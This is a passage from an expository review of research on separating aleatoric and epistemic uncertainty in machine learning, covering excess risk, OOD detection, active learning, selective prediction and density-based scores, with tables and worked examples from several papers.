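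The OOD images for CIFAR-10 came from CIFAR-100 ("near") and four less similar datasets ("far"). For each DCIC dataset, they came from the other DCIC datasets. For APPA-REAL, the near set was the faces of drawn figures, dolls and animals, which have no apparent age to estimate, and the far sets were general photographs.

| Rank correlation between excess risk and | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
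|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection, near | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| OOD detection, far | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| The same test with another random seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The last row shows that random variation in training is not the main reason for the low correlations. The DCIC medians leave out three datasets on which the excess-risk rankings from different seeds did not agree reliably.

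Some methods ranked very differently from one measure to another. DDU had the highest average AUROC on DCIC, 0.921, but was fourteenth of fifteen at finding excess risk. Its rescaled area was 0.949, barely better than a random order would give. On CIFAR-10H, deep ensembles were best at near-OOD detection and active learning but eighth at finding excess risk. On APPA-REAL, PostNet was best at finding excess risk but worst at active learning.

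These correlations are reliable for the methods tested, but fourteen methods are a small sample to generalize from. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.53 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, and the 0.18 on CIFAR-10H is compatible with a correlation of 0.6 among methods in general. Paplhám and colleagues also used only one architecture per dataset, and another architecture or larger images could change the rankings. Mucsányi and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), found that rankings of uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted those on ImageNet.

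The ranking of methods by their ability to find excess risk also depends on the loss, even on one dataset. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings under different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44. Evidential networks ranked first under log loss and thirteenth under the Brier score. With the Brier score or the zero-one loss, the agreement with OOD detection rose to between 0.22 and 0.53.

### Aleatoric scores that find excess risk

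On CIFAR-10H under log loss, the aleatoric score ordered the images by excess risk better than the epistemic score did for 13 of the 14 methods, though most of the differences were small. This result is harder to reconcile with the scores' usual names. For the deep ensemble, the rescaled area (lower is better) was 0.450 with the aleatoric score and 0.478 with the epistemic one. Under zero-one loss, the aleatoric score did better for all 14 methods, and the deep ensemble's area was 0.072 with the aleatoric score and 0.347 with the epistemic one. The epistemic score for that loss leaves many images tied at zero.

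The original CIFAR-10 labels probably explain part of this. Suppose a network trained on them gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 both for a clear photograph and for one on which annotators split 60–40 between cat and dog. Its excess risk under log loss is 0.01 nats on the clear photograph and 1.18 nats on the ambiguous one. Excess risk is concentrated on ambiguous images, so a score that detects ambiguity also detects excess risk. On CIFAR-10H, the true Bayes risk and the true excess risk had a rank correlation of 0.87, which fits this explanation.

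The high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found between aleatoric and epistemic estimates may therefore partly reflect a real correlation between the true quantities.

On CIFAR-10H, evidential networks ordered images by excess risk better than any other method under log loss, but they did poorly in other respects. Their aleatoric and epistemic scores ranked images almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.999, and their errors were so large that their area before rescaling was the worst of all fourteen methods.

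### Choosing labels by the true excess risk

In DCIC and APPA-REAL, people have also labelled the training images many times. Paplhám and colleagues could therefore calculate the current model's true excess risk on every image in the pool and use it as the acquisition score. Poor results with this score can't be blamed on inaccurate estimates of excess risk.

On most DCIC datasets, the experiments started with 500 labelled images and added 500 in each of eight rounds. In one version, choosing an image revealed the whole distribution of its votes, while in the other it revealed only the majority label, which is closer to ordinary practice. The table gives accuracy averaged over the rounds in the majority-label version, for the four datasets on which standard scores were also run.

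| Images chosen by | MiceBone | Pig | Plankton | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.771 | 0.510 | 0.872 | 0.817 |
| True excess risk | 0.775 | 0.477 | 0.856 | 0.809 |
| True total risk | 0.771 | 0.449 | 0.851 | 0.797 |
| True Bayes risk | 0.765 | 0.460 | 0.800 | 0.776 |
| Best standard score | 0.791 | 0.513 | 0.887 | 0.843 |

With majority labels, choosing images by their true excess risk did worse than choosing at random in every run on six of the seven datasets tested, by as much as 7.4% on Benthic. When labeling an image revealed its whole distribution of votes, the result stayed within 3% of random choice. The last row of the table overstates how well standard scores do, because it shows the best one picked after the fact. But across both versions, standard scores such as the entropy of the network's prediction beat the true excess risk in 79 of 81 comparisons.

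The results give some support to the usual argument for epistemic scores. With majority labels, selecting images by true excess risk worked better than selecting them by true total risk on all seven datasets, so subtracting the Bayes risk helped when the values were exact. After the last round, the networks trained on images with high excess risk were also more accurate than those trained on random images on five of the seven datasets. Their lower average accuracy across rounds therefore came mainly from the earlier rounds, when the networks had seen few ordinary examples.

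On APPA-REAL, choosing images to label by their true excess risk worked better than choosing at random for all fourteen methods when labelling an image revealed all its votes. With a deep ensemble, the mean error was 6.32 years with random choice, 6.12 with the true excess risk and 6.09 with the ensemble's own epistemic score. For ten of the fourteen methods, the method's own epistemic or total score worked better than the true excess risk, usually by a small margin.

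With one label per face, the true excess risk instead beat the epistemic score for ten of the fourteen methods. For one method, however, selecting by true excess risk raised the error to 26.9 years, compared with 7.3 for random selection. The case against excess risk as an acquisition score is therefore much weaker on the age data than on DCIC, where it is clear.

Choosing inputs to label by an inaccurate estimate of excess risk can work better than choosing them by its exact value, because the best input to label next is the one whose label is expected to reduce error the most, and that input may not have high excess risk. For example, the entropy of a network's prediction is high near class boundaries, where one label may affect many predictions.

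Paplhám and colleagues found a related pattern in 31 active-learning experiments on CIFAR-10 that retrained the same network and differed only in the acquisition score. Under the Brier score, experiments whose networks had lower mean excess risk nearly always had higher average accuracy (rank correlation 0.98). Accuracy was less closely related to how well the epistemic score ordered the images by excess risk (0.47). Under log loss, the two correlations were 0.76 and 0.17. Success in active learning therefore depends on reducing excess risk, which is only loosely related to locating it.

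### Limiting total risk and excess risk together

Someone who lets a model abstain may want to limit both total risk and excess risk. A hospital might want few wrong diagnoses, which means low total risk, and might also want to use the model only where it is nearly as good as any predictor could be, which means low excess risk. Paplhám and colleagues asked which inputs a model should accept if it is to accept as many as possible while keeping their average total risk and average excess risk within set limits.

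Write A for the Bayes risk at an input and E for the excess risk, so that the total risk is A + E. Their theorem states that the best rule accepts an input when

(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ,

where λ lies between 1/2 and 1 and the limits determine both λ and τ. The main step of the proof gives each limit a price, u for total risk and v for excess risk. Accepting an input then costs u(A + E) + vE, or uA + (u + v)E, and the best rule accepts the inputs for which this cost is below a constant. Dividing by 2u + v makes the two weights add up to one. The weight on E is never the smaller one, because excess risk counts towards both limits.

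λ is 1/2 if only total risk matters, which makes the rule rank inputs by total risk, and 1 if only excess risk matters, which removes the Bayes risk from the ranking. For example, suppose annotators split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one image and the model predicts the same split. Under log loss, the Bayes risk A is 0.69 and the excess risk E is 0. On a second image, every annotator chooses "cat" but the model gives it a probability of only 0.55, so A is 0 and E is 0.60. Ranking by total risk rejects the first image before the second, and ranking by excess risk rejects the second before the first. The order changes when λ passes 0.54.

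The theorem assumes that the true values of A and E are known. It gives a good reason to estimate the two parts separately, since a model with both estimates could adapt to any pair of limits. But this helps only if total risk and excess risk rank some inputs differently. On CIFAR-10H their rank correlation is 0.99, so every permitted value of λ gives almost the same order. This similarity also explains why the rankings of methods by excess risk and by total risk correlate at 0.96 there.

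Training on the whole distribution of votes separates total risk from excess risk better, because a network that learns how often people disagree has less excess risk on ambiguous images. On DCIC, it lowered the median correlation between the two from 0.95 to 0.76. Among the datasets where excess-risk rankings agreed reliably across seeds, the correlation was lowest on Pig and Treeversity#6, at about 0.5. With this training, the rankings of methods by total risk and by excess risk correlated at only 0.25 on Treeversity#6.

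Paplhám and colleagues used these two datasets to test whether separate estimates help in practice. They measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-offs between coverage, total risk and excess risk, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is a random order. Even with the best weighted sum of a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates, the typical shortfall was 0.40 on Pig and 0.28 on Treeversity#6. This was only 4% lower on Pig and 9% lower on Treeversity#6 than with the method's best single score. They chose the weights using the test images, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new data.

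## What researchers propose instead of one epistemic score

Researchers who doubt that one epistemic score can serve every task disagree about the alternative, partly because they define epistemic uncertainty differently. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) catalogues the popular definitions and concludes that they contradict each other. Aldomà and colleagues draw on that catalogue to list three meanings: how many models remain plausible, how much the models' predictions differ, and how low the input's density is in a network's feature space.

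The first two meanings rank the earlier coins in opposite orders. A coin of unknown bias leaves infinitely many plausible models and a coin with two identical faces leaves only two, but those two disagree completely, so the second coin has higher mutual information. Feature density can differ from both because it depends on where the input lies, not on what the models predict there.

Kirchhof and his co-authors want to replace the two categories with a wider range of uncertainties, each useful for some practical task. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), by the same three researchers, calls the two categories too limited for systems that converse with a user. For example, a vague question may remain unclear however much training data the system has, but a follow-up question could settle what the user means.

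*JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate both kinds of uncertainty together, emphasizes what the definitions have in common. Under these definitions, someone who knew the exact label probabilities at an input would have no epistemic uncertainty there, and any remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric. The definitions diverge when those probabilities aren't known exactly.

### Starting from the decision

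*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* attributes the confusion to using two words for many quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training labels, the randomness in the test labels, the average entropy of a model's members, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited training. These quantities can be equal in special cases but generally differ. The paper proposes starting from the decision that someone has to make.

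Write z for the unknown quantity that matters, a for an action, and ℓ(a, z) for the resulting loss. After n training examples, the model has a belief pₙ(z). Its uncertainty is the loss it expects from the best action available:

h(pₙ) = the minimum over a of Σ pₙ(z) ℓ(a, z).

The decision determines which uncertainty measure h to use. For forecasting a number under squared error, h is the variance, and for reporting probabilities under log loss, it is the entropy.

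Now suppose someone collects m more labels by following a policy π, a rule for choosing which data to collect. The expected uncertainty reduction is

EUR(π, m) = h(pₙ) − the average of h(pₙ₊ₘ),

where the average runs over the labels that the policy might produce. As m grows without limit, this becomes the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the rest is irreducible. The definition needs only the predictions before and after training, so it applies to any learning method. It also makes reducibility depend on the policy, as in Young's three-part division. In Young's construction, a policy that collects only type A labels has an expected reduction of zero for type B, while one type B label removes all ln 2 nats.

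For example, suppose a forecaster treats every bias of a coin as equally likely and predicts the next toss under log loss. The entropy of the forecast starts at 0.693 nats. After one toss, the forecaster gives 2/3 to the side that came up, and the entropy falls to 0.637, a reduction of 0.057. If the coin is in fact fair, unlimited tosses return the forecast to 1/2 and the entropy to 0.693, so the long-run reduction is zero. The forecaster doesn't know the coin is fair, so it can only average over the biases it considers possible. This gives an expected long-run reduction of 0.193, which is the mutual information.

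Practical estimates have the same problem, since the model has to simulate unseen labels. They also usually assume that the model will learn from those labels by exact Bayesian updating. For one new label, the estimate is BALD when z is the model's parameters and EPIG when z is the label of a random test input. Because errors in the simulation tend to grow with m, the paper recommends estimating the reduction from a few labels and paying less attention to the long-run split.

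A fall in uncertainty does not guarantee a better prediction. After one toss of the fair coin, the forecaster is 0.057 nats less uncertain, but the forecast's excess risk has risen from 0 to 0.059. If the forecaster's beliefs are sound, the toss still helps on average over all the coins the forecaster considers possible, lowering the expected excess risk from 0.193 to 0.137. The paper warns that a model's uncertainty is not a reliable guide to whether the model is right, and that only outside data can test this.

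For active learning, this approach favours scores that target the test predictions, and EPIG's advantage over BALD on three versions of MNIST supports it. The paper reports no OOD detection experiments, but its reasoning can be applied there. The unknown z is then whether the input came from the training distribution, and the loss counts false alarms and misses. A classifier trained only on familiar classes assigns no probability to that z. Its entropy and mutual information both measure uncertainty about the label, which Li and colleagues likewise argue differs from uncertainty about where the input came from.

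### Choosing the loss to fit the task

Hofman and colleagues keep the division into total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but choose the loss to suit the task. Their clearest case is selective prediction, in which a model abstains on some inputs and researchers measure its average loss on the rest. They prove that it is best to abstain first on the inputs with the highest expected loss. Total uncertainty is the model's estimate of that expected loss, provided that it is computed with the same loss function as the evaluation.

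The choice of loss can reverse the order. The table gives the total uncertainty of two averaged predictions for three labels.

| Averaged prediction | Zero-one loss | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.95 |

A model should abstain on the first input before the second if it is judged by accuracy, but on the second before the first if it is judged by the Brier score or log loss. This is compatible with Franc and Paplhám's rule, which uses expected excess risk, because their setup penalizes a model only for the excess risk of its predictions.

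The same reasoning suggests using zero-one loss for active learning when accuracy is the goal, and Hofman and colleagues' experiments supported this. It gives much less guidance on OOD detection, because AUROC involves no loss on the labels that the score could match. They therefore rely on experiments to choose a score for OOD detection. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* recommends mutual information, but only in preference to other epistemic scores.

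### Keeping the distinction and stating what can change

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defend the two categories in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). Kotelevskii and Panov had earlier found that Bayes risk usually beat excess risk at detecting images of unknown classes. In Alamri and colleagues' summary, the defence is that the split is always relative to a modelling setup, which states whether the data, the features or the set of possible models may change. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another, as with the two classes that overlap until someone measures a second feature. On this view, the critics have found flaws in particular formulas or hidden assumptions, but not in the distinction itself.

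Young's construction is a harder case for the relative view. If the setup allows only more type A data, the view must call the uncertainty about type B aleatoric, even though a single type B label would remove it. A defender can accept this, because the setup excludes that label. But an engineer who heard only the word "aleatoric" might conclude that type B labels are inherently random and never collect one. The terms are therefore safe to use only with a description of the setup, and Alamri and colleagues agree that they are meaningful on that condition.

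The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty does not by itself predict which score will do best at OOD detection or active learning. Its defenders can attribute any failure of mutual information to the formula rather than the distinction, so their position is hard to test. The claim that the distinction is indispensable is easier to test, because it implies that some tasks need separate estimates of each kind of uncertainty. In theory, limiting total risk and excess risk together is one such task, but separate estimates helped only slightly in Paplhám and colleagues' tests. Subtracting the true Bayes risk improved their choice of images to label, but choosing at random usually worked better.

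### Adding uncertainty about the input itself

Malinin and Gales's 2018 paper on prior networks proposed a third category, distributional uncertainty, for inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Like an evidential network, a prior network outputs a distribution over the label probabilities. This distribution is meant to be narrow for familiar inputs, including ambiguous ones, and flat for unfamiliar ones. With two labels, for example, the narrow Beta(100, 100) and the flat Beta(1, 1) both average to 50–50, but the mutual information is about 0.0025 nats for the first and 0.193 nats for the second.

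Under this approach, the width of the distribution should detect OOD inputs even when many familiar inputs are ambiguous. Since a network doesn't learn the right width from ordinary labels, Malinin and Gales also trained on examples of OOD inputs, with a flat distribution as the target. The detector's performance then depends on how closely those examples resemble the inputs it later receives.

Aldomà and colleagues instead estimate how probable the input itself is. They multiply the density of the input given the training data D by the usual prediction:

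p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) p(y | x, D).

The first factor expresses domain uncertainty, and the second contains the aleatoric and epistemic parts. A confident prediction on an implausible input therefore gets a low value, whereas mutual information may not flag the input if all the ensemble members are confident.

They tested the idea on their mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, removing the images with the worst scores and measuring accuracy on the rest. The epistemic score worked worst. The aleatoric score and the highest class probability did better, and multiplying the class probability by the true input density did much better still. They describe this last score as an oracle that nobody could use in practice. The true density of photographs is unknown, so the oracle presumably relied on knowing which images were house numbers. The experiment shows how much a perfect domain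 score could add, but not whether an estimated density would help.

Another of their results counts more directly against the epistemic score. They grouped images by aleatoric score and found that groups with a larger share of house numbers had lower average epistemic scores. So the networks' predictions tended to disagree less on house numbers than on photographs with similar aleatoric scores. The networks were small and not very accurate, so the result may not hold for better ones.

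#### When a better density model is a worse detector

Li and colleagues argue that density models have fundamental limitations of their own as OOD detectors. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite 2019 experiments by Nalisnick and others in which deep generative models gave some OOD images higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones. They also cite evidence that these models tend to give simpler images higher likelihoods.

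An exact density can fail in the same way. Suppose familiar images have 1,000 independent pixels, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The log density of an image under the familiar distribution is a constant minus half the sum of its squared pixels. That sum is about 1,000 for familiar images and 250 for OOD images, with very little spread, so almost every OOD image has a higher density than every familiar one. Improving a density model can therefore make it a worse detector, since flagging low-density images gives an AUROC of 0.5 when the model has learned nothing and assigns every image the same density, but close to 0 when the density is exact.

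One remedy is to divide the density by that of a background model, as Ren and others proposed in 2019. The result is meant to approximate the ideal density ratio, so its success depends on how well the background model represents the OOD inputs. Another remedy is to measure density in a network's feature space, where simple pixel statistics matter less. But a classifier may never learn the features that would distinguish an unfamiliar class. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used distance in its feature space to detect dogs, with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. With larger networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required the OOD images, and the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

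The joint score also combines two terms with very different scales. In the pixel example, the log density of familiar images has a standard deviation of about 22 nats, while the log of the highest class probability can vary by at most 2.3 nats with ten classes. The product would therefore rank images almost entirely by density. Aldomà and colleagues concede that a low product does not show which source of uncertainty caused it. They mention an alternative that avoids both problems, which is to use the density first to decide whether to run the classifier on the input.

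They did not test active learning. A density could help there because it measures how common an input is, which excess risk does not. But choosing inputs for their low density would waste labels on rare and irrelevant inputs, as BALD does.

### Deriving the measures from a loss and a model

Alamri, Caprio and Brown argue that researchers shouldn't have to debate measures of uncertainty, because the measures follow from the choice of a model and a strictly proper loss. Their starting point, subjective risk, reverses the roles in the usual total risk. Total risk draws labels from the true probabilities p and penalizes the prediction q. Subjective risk draws labels from q and penalizes p:

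subjective risk = Σ q(y) ℓ(p, y), summed over the labels y.

It is high when the model expects labels that are rare in reality. Averaged over the members of an ensemble, it splits into three terms:

expected subjective risk = grounding + disagreement + average entropy.

Under log loss, the last two terms are the mutual information and the average entropy of the members. The grounding term is the KL divergence from the averaged prediction to the truth. The table gives the terms in nats for a coin and a two-member ensemble.

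| Members' predictions for heads | True probability | Grounding | Disagreement | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.693 |

The first two rows have identical uncertainty scores, and only the grounding term shows that the averaged prediction is exactly right in one and badly wrong in the other.

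This derivation turns Wimmer and colleagues' axioms into requirements on the loss. Alamri and colleagues prove that only a quadratic loss, such as the Brier score, always leaves the disagreement unchanged when all the predictions shift together. With two labels, however, a quadratic loss cannot give an unlimited penalty to a model that expects a label that never occurs. Log loss can, but it violates the shift requirement, so no loss has both properties in the two-label case.

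The choice of loss often matters less for ranking. For two labels, they prove that if every prediction lies between ε and 1 − ε, the mutual information is between 2 and 1/(2ε(1 − ε)) times the variance of the predictions. For predictions between 0.1 and 0.9, these factors are 2 and 5.6, so mutual information and variance can rank two inputs differently only if the larger variance is less than 2.8 times the smaller.

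Their analysis also covers the two epistemic scores that did worst when Schweighofer and colleagues used them to choose MNIST digits to label. If one ensemble member predicts (1/2, 1/2, 0) and another predicts (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), both scores are infinite because of the zero, while the mutual information is only 0.132 nats.

Alamri and colleagues also insist that calling uncertainty "reducible" requires naming what would reduce it, which could be data, computation or a more flexible model. They trained networks on a simulated problem with two labels and known probabilities. Networks with only one or two units per hidden layer were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, even with 20,000 examples. Widening the networks removed this extra uncertainty, which the usual reading would attribute to noisy labels because more data did not remove it. When a network was flexible enough, more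 data made it more uncertain, because it had been overconfident and its predictions were approaching the true probabilities.

A badly wrong model can have the same subjective risk as a perfect one, which raises doubts about subjective risk as a practical measure. If a coin is fair, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.99 has a subjective risk of 0.693 nats, the same as a model that gives 0.5. Alamri and colleagues reply that the terms have to be read separately, and the grounding term, which is 0.637 nats for the first model, does reveal the error. But calculating it requires the true probabilities, just as excess risk does. Repeated human labels, like those in CIFAR-10H, would make it possible to estimate the grounding term on real photographs. Alamri and colleagues' theory does not say which term should rank inputs for OOD detection or active learning, and they tested neither task.
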